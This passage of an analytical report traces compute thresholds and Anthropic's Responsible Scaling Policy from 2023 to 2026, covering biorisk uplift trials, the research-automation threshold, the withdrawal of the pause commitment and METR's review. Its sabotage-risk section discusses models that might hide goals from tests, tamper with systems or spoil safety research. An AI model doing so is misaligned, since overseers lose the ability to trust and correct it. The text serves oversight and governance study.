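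All five models are far below the American threshold of 10^26. In 2024 the policy analyst Dean Ball judged that SB 1047 would probably not have covered o1-preview or the smaller o1-mini, although the bill's sponsors wrote it for the next generation of frontier models (*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional).

### Rules that end with training

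In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubted that the AI Act's phrase about "cumulative" training compute would cover the new sources of capability in reasoning models unless officials interpreted it broadly. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted the phrase to include the later stages of training, but not inference.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveys the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and a British code of practice, none of which attaches a duty to inference. The survey leaves out SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but their compute thresholds also count only training. Ansari illustrates the problem with a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, and perhaps only 10^24 in one that can sample many answers or reason at length.

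A threshold on inference compute would be hard to design because the amount isn't a fixed property of the model. The same model may answer a short question for one user and run for a week for another. A cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses, but it would have to look into private requests to check what the compute is for, and nobody can meter a model that people run on their own machines. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a state determined to evade it.

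### The case for dropping compute lines

Two months before o1's preview, the computer scientist Sara Hooker predicted much of this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the existing thresholds shortsighted, noting that no government had justified its choice of number and that small models increasingly outperformed large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. She expected gains from better data, post-training and inference to keep weakening the link between compute and risk. She recommended a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, and an index that combines compute with other measures.

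Ball objected that no adjustment to the compute threshold could work for long. Legislators would have to keep raising it to spare small companies, and each increase would exempt models as capable as those it once covered. Ball also expected developers to spread training runs over many data centres, which would make the total compute easier to hide. He accepted compute thresholds for a temporary purpose, such as getting the four largest companies to talk to the government about their plans.

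### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds, like Heim and Koessler, wanted to use them only to select which models a regulator examines. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in autumn 2024, proposes that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and that the government impose restrictions only if the tests find some. A large but harmless model would therefore be tested but not restricted.

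Without a filter, the article argues, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every model, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not. To account for models like o1, legislators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. California included that last option in an early draft of SB 1047 but later removed it.

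Hooker and Ball were right that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and the defenders' own example supports them. The Transformer article suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount people expected GPT-5 to use. A threshold of 2 × 10^26 would have fitted that description in 2024, but GPT-5 would have fallen below it. Hooker's proposed moving threshold would also have missed DeepSeek-V3.2 if it tracked the models with the most compute, though an index that included test results could have caught it.

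But the evidence since 2025 also supports the claim that new capabilities appear first in models from the companies with the most compute. DeepSeek, which had some of the best results below the EU's threshold, said it was 3 to 6 months behind the leaders in reasoning. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones in hacking ability. Small models also get part of their strength from large ones through distillation. A regulator who examines only the largest models would probably still see most new dangers first.

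Ball's concern about hidden training runs has less support so far. DeepSeek and Xiaomi published the parameter and token counts that put their models below the threshold. They stayed below it by using better methods and had no need to conceal anything. The defenders' point about the burden of testing also holds, at least for the Commission, whose 36 evaluators could not examine every general-purpose model on the European market.

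The filter is weakest after the first few months. A regulator may learn from the largest models that some ability is dangerous. Half a year later, a model below the threshold may have the same ability, and its developer would have no duty to test for it. The Commission can then designate the smaller model, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

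## Anthropic's capability triggers, 2023 to early 2026

A capability trigger can apply to a small model that falls below a compute threshold. Anthropic built a safety policy on such triggers in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months. Anthropic no longer had to forecast how much compute a dangerous model would need, but it had to assume that its tests would show when a model was close to a dangerous ability, and that safeguards would be ready by the time a model had it.

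### How the first policy worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) drew on work by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group that later became the nonprofit METR. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level is an if-then commitment. The levels concern only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

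| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as unreliable weapons advice (Claude 2) | Training to refuse harmful requests, basic security |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of acting and copying itself without human help | Security against criminals and terrorists, filters, tests by outside experts |
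| ASL-4 | To define before training an ASL-3 model | To define later |

A model would meet Anthropic's ASL-3 trigger for autonomy if it passed half of a set of computer tasks that each take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as a pass, because Anthropic thought a model that succeeded 10% of the time could easily be improved. The trigger for biological weapons had no numerical threshold yet, because the company was still working out with outside experts which abilities mattered.

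Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It meant the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

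If a test result triggered a warning, training could continue only if the next level's security measures were ready. Otherwise Anthropic would pause and investigate. If the test was too cautious, the company would write a better one. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

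Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it expected any early definition to go out of date. It did forecast that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two". It activated the ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later, so that forecast was good, but its assumptions about measurement were less accurate.

### The first year of testing

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and found several lapses that it considered to pose minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished the latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Omitting these techniques can make a model look safer than it is.

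The review also showed that nobody knew how large the safety buffer was. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide a sixfold margin, and it admitted that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on rough predictions and past observations instead. Setting such a buffer requires knowing how quickly a particular skill, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment, improves with effective compute. Anthropic estimated effective compute from general measures, such as how well a model predicts text, and these give little idea of when a particular skill will appear.

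Anthropic considered the uncertainty acceptable for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, although OpenAI had released o1 a month earlier. The 2023 policy had also assumed that extra training was cheap. Its definition of ASL-3 covered abilities that someone could add to a model for less than 1% of its total training cost. DeepSeek soon exceeded that limit with R1.

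Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Whether this was safe depends on the rate of progress. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier worked example, it increases 3.5-fold in six months, well within a sixfold buffer. Epoch AI's central estimates are that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold. Together these imply a sevenfold increase in six months, more than the buffer allows. Anthropic would then have to rely on its other trigger, a fourfold increase in compute, to prompt a test in time.

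### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model didn't need ASL-3 safeguards but that a successor soon might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing the safeguards before any model required them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in place.

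Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. By then, its policy required such safeguards for any model that it could not show to be sufficiently far below a capability threshold. The company said it might remove them if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

Much of the doubt came from an experiment in planning a biological attack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

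Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the internet group averaged 25%, users of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and users of Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70%. Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but its margin of error was 13 percentage points, so its true score could have been above 70%. Every plan written with Opus 4 still contained critical failures. Sonnet 4, with a margin of 11 points, was clearly below the threshold, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

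The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check questions and answers in real time and block those that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security measures, including a rule that two people must approve access to a model's weights and limits on outgoing data that make it hard to copy such a large file unnoticed. Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders its security standard required it to guard against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders.

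The safeguards also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The trigger had worked as intended, but for eleven months Anthropic failed to apply the required safeguard there.

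### A laboratory trial that took too long

Someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out, because laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by watching and doing. Experts disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024 and found no benefit from Claude. But the trial had only eight participants, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company then helped pay for a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

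The nonprofit Active Site ran that trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience each had up to 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The tasks used harmless materials but modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

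To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
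| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but only nine people in the whole trial completed all three tasks, so the difference means little. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the models could have helped a good deal or not at all.

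The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, which beginners were unlikely to notice. A trained biologist might get much more from the same model, but the trial did not test that.

By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models were out of date. One of the trial's senior authors, in an essay for METR (2026), counted four frontier models that companies released during the trial. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay proposes running such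 trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests that companies use on each new model are still reliable.

Those quick tests were no longer useful. On a set of virology questions, human experts scored 22%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic considered safe under ASL-2, scored 40%. A high score can't show that a model is dangerous, though a low one could once have shown that it was harmless. Anthropic (2026) later called this the "zone of ambiguity", in which its models passed most of the quick tests, but firmer evidence took so long to gather that stronger models were available before it was ready.

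Other studies widened the disagreement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month as the laboratory trial, found that AI greatly improved beginners' results on computer-based biology tasks, in some cases beyond those of experts. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that safety assessments relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, citing a Norwegian terrorist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

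### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic faced similar ambiguity over models that might do the company's own research. In March 2025 it had set a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

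Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out had become harder and more subjective. The tests helped even less with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model scored near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. It scored 0.613 on another set, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. It also solved about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in a public programming test.

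Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They said the model could not manage ambiguous work lasting a week and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities. Their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

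The survey was weak evidence. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of the model replacing a researcher would have answered no, and so would someone who thought it impossible. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, their unanimous answer would be statistically compatible with about one in six of its technical staff disagreeing.

METR, an outside reviewer, also criticised the small sample and the wording. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field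 of research.

Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway. It had tried the format on Opus 4 in 2025, and when it launched Opus 4.5 it promised a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. In these reports, Anthropic assesses whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, for example by hiding flaws in code or spoiling safety research.

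Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.6 had consistent dangerous goals, and judged it not capable enough to hide such goals from the tests. It also doubted that the model could carry out a long plan without revealing it in its written reasoning, and it monitored some of the model's work. From this, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic largely met the duty attached to AI R&D-4 by publishing the report, without having to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic again found that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, and judged that it was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

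### Acting on doubt

The main advantage of acting when a company can't rule out a danger is speed. If Anthropic had waited for the laboratory trial, it would have released Opus 4 without the new safeguards, and nine months later it would have had an inconclusive result about that generation of models. According to the METR essay, classifiers also take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals. Anthropic found the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards reasonable, so adding them unnecessarily would have been acceptable.

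A safeguard adopted because of uncertainty is hard to remove, since the uncertainty may never be resolved. Anthropic now applies ASL-3 to any model with general abilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and no longer repeats the planning experiment on its most capable models. It kept the safeguards after the disappointing laboratory results, which was sensible given how uncertain those results were. The classifiers can block biologists' legitimate questions, but Anthropic exempts some users after checking them, including up to 10,000 at one large life-sciences company. This lets the safeguards stay in place without stopping all legitimate biology work.

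Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, it could tell them only that its model might be dangerous, which it admitted was a weak case for action across the industry.

Applying a safeguard without being sure it is needed works best when the safeguard is affordable, as classifiers and a written report were. At higher levels, the necessary safeguard might not exist. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company facing such a requirement has a strong incentive to conclude that its model is below the threshold, even on weak evidence.

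In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 had not crossed the next biological threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to pause training if a model came close to a level before the security for that level was ready, but Anthropic had withdrawn that commitment in February.

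## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking the commitment over any model. It withdrew the commitment because it no longer trusted the forecasts on which it had based it, especially the forecast that rivals and governments would act once models became dangerous.

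### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had described earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on GovAI's blog, that Anthropic has removed this language and no longer implies it will pause. The table compares the old policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

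| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and release | No general duty to pause |
| More capable future models | Safety levels with rising requirements | A "strong argument" that risk is low, recommended to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required |
| Security against state hackers | Company commitment at higher levels | Industry recommendation |
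| Overall level of risk | Reports on single models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Plans for better safeguards | ASL-4 and above largely undefined | A public Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| A rival's better safeguard | No duty to match it | "Significant effort" to match it at similar or lower cost |

Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every developer should take. It will keep its ASL-3 safeguards either way. It recommends stronger security for all developers, but says it can't commit to that unilaterally.

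Anthropic still has two duties to delay a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither duty covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

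Version 3.0 also removed AI R&D-4, the threshold that Anthropic had struggled to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier, and the affirmative case it required. A new category, high-stakes sabotage, covers some of the same risks, because Anthropic must now report whether models with wide access to its systems could tamper with their successors. But the only remaining threshold for AI research was much higher.

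### The forecasts behind Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels.

In 2023 Anthropic expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold, and that this would help it persuade others to act, but its tests left it unsure whether a threshold had been crossed. That uncertainty was a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to give up pausing altogether. It does make a pause harder to operate, because a pause that begins in doubt may last until someone resolves the doubt. However, Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 safeguards despite such doubt, without needing anyone else's agreement. Version 3.0 doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because Anthropic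 concedes that two parties may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

The political forecast was that, by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would recognize the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. In February, Anthropic said that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". California, New York and the EU already required developers to publish or file safety frameworks, partly modeled on Anthropic's own, but those laws mostly let developers decide how strong the safeguards should be. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was encouraging companies to police themselves. Congress has since paid more attention, but the FRONTIER Act is still only a bill.

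Anthropic had some influence over this forecast. Williams and Freund argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should by its own logic be pressing harder for strong regulation, though they recognise that the politics are difficult.

Anthropic based its third reason on RAND's finding about the most capable state hackers, which concerns SL5, RAND's highest security level. Version 3.0 also turned SL4, the level below, into a recommendation, and the finding about SL5 does not explain that change.

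The pause was meant for cases in which a safeguard was not ready, so a missing safeguard is a reason to drop it only if pausing does more harm than going ahead. Anthropic argued that pausing would do more harm. It said that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

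This argument is strongest for a company in the middle of the field, whose absence would hardly affect its rivals. It is weaker for a leading company, because a pause would delay the most advanced models, at least until someone caught up. Anthropic allowed for this by keeping a duty to delay when it has a clear lead. The company had earlier forecast that rivals would follow its example. It withdrew its promise because it now forecast that they would not, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

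The earlier forecast had partly come true. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, described the substantive uptake as somewhat limited in a discussion that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### Exceptions in the earlier versions

The 2023 policy already allowed an exception to the pause in extreme emergencies, and Anthropic broadened it considerably in October 2024. Under the new version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that one more unsafe model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making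 the case for regulation to the US government.

Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle, and that version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic previously began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz sees a larger change, because the old exception required another developer to have reached the threshold first or be about to, whereas Anthropic may now get there first without the safeguards it recommends.

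Few people outside the company seem to have read the promise as conditional, and some of its staff encouraged the stricter reading. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Thomas later conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism. He also recalled staff discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before it appeared.

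Anthropic's remaining justification was that the pause commitment discouraged honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The exception also gave Anthropic an incentive to claim that its own model added little risk, even if that was untrue, because it could then go ahead. Removing the pause should make the company more willing to admit what its models can do, but the admission now obliges it to do much less.

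### Karnofsky's defence and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He thinks companies do not know enough to choose binding commitments years ahead, and that ambitious public goals drive the work better. He accepts that the move away from an implied pause is the biggest change in the new policy. He fears that "overreaching" can do harm when there is no broad political support for slowing AI down.

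Thomas also argued that the voluntary policy had avoided lock-in. One of its purposes was to test if-then commitments before governments wrote them into law. Crisp thresholds proved extremely hard to specify years in advance, but only company policies contained them, so no legislature had to repeal anything. On this view, the failed experiment was useful because it showed lawmakers a design to avoid.

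Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not have paused merely to honour an unworkable promise, and credits it for saying so before it had to break the promise. But he objects that people had relied on it. Staff had used it to answer critics, and others in the discussion said it had helped Anthropic recruit safety-minded researchers and argue for voluntary measures when governments were considering stricter ones. He now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in the same piece, liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

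The withdrawal was still drawing criticism in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the withdrawn commitment, but the statement's main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

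Williams and Freund at first viewed the withdrawal negatively but became more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and preferred an open withdrawal to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep. They valued the Risk Reports because these cover some models that the company uses only internally and explain its decisions to go ahead. But they expected that if Anthropic admitted unacceptable risk in a report, it would cause far less alarm than a pause would, and they feared that other companies would weaken their policies without adding any reports.

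Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment when its forecasts failed, but it kept the ASL-3 safeguards in operation and repaired thresholds that it could not measure. The difference lies mainly in what each commitment required Anthropic to give up. It had already built the ASL-3 safeguards and found them manageable, while a pause would have meant losing its place among the leading developers. Its procedure for changing the policy made both the repairs and the withdrawal easy. The board approves a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, and Anthropic may publish the text on the day it takes effect. The company can therefore correct a poor definition or remove the main promise without giving anyone outside advance notice.

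### Redefining the research threshold

Anthropic revised the new policy three times by the end of May. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, the main change was to the research threshold. Readers had been unsure whether compressing two years of progress into one meant doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the progress itself. Anthropic chose the latter and gave two ways to meet the threshold:

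- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities that it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate is harder than it may sound, because yearly gains multiply. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which takes an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). So even a large rise in output may not meet the threshold. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. More code does not speed up progress proportionately if experiments still have to wait for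 chips or good ideas.

Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so even when the policy did not require it.

Version 3.2, of 29 April, changed the rules for outside review. Version 3.0 had required a review only if a Risk Report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed important information from the public text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. In version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which it said would make the threshold fit the danger better. The change came shortly before Anthropic's close call on Claude Fable 5. The timing invites suspicion, but outsiders can see what changed because the company publishes a marked-up copy of each revision.

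A further version took effect in July. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic now compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. This rate is easier to measure than the rate that would have occurred without AI, because nobody can observe the latter.

### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal benchmark scores and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

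The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous 18 months.

| METR's estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
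| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The figure was lower when all developers were included, and METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the results may not carry over to messier work, where answers are harder to check.

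Whether these figures meet the threshold depends on its wording. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI has raised it by a factor of only about 1.6. If the threshold is read as a comparison with the rate without AI, progress was still short of the doubling in version 3.1. Compared with a past rate, as in the July version, progress had almost reached the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

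The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe which of them depended on the removed evidence.

The assessment also tested whether Anthropic would declare a crossing more readily once it no longer had to pause. In its public August Risk Report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated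 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

So the temptation to stay just below a threshold remained after Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. Outside review exposed the difference only because METR had seen the private report.

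Anthropic changed its position in November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy had allowed for this since April by counting expected as well as observed progress. The prospectus may also have encouraged candour, since American companies can be liable for misleading investors about risks.

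If progress had doubled, the 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to have the next level of safeguards ready, pause, or invoke its exception for reckless rivals. Under version 3.1, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish a Risk Report with outside review. It must delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are safer.

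Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On 30 November, the company announced on its own initiative that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

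## The rise in hacking ability in 2026 and three company frameworks

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's policy took effect without the pause commitment, its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model proved far better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety policies built on capability triggers, but each treated hacking differently, so the rapid rise in hacking ability tested three different designs.

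### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, though in a test that left out some of the browser's defences. It also solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public benchmark, on each of ten tries, so Cybench could no longer measure improvement.

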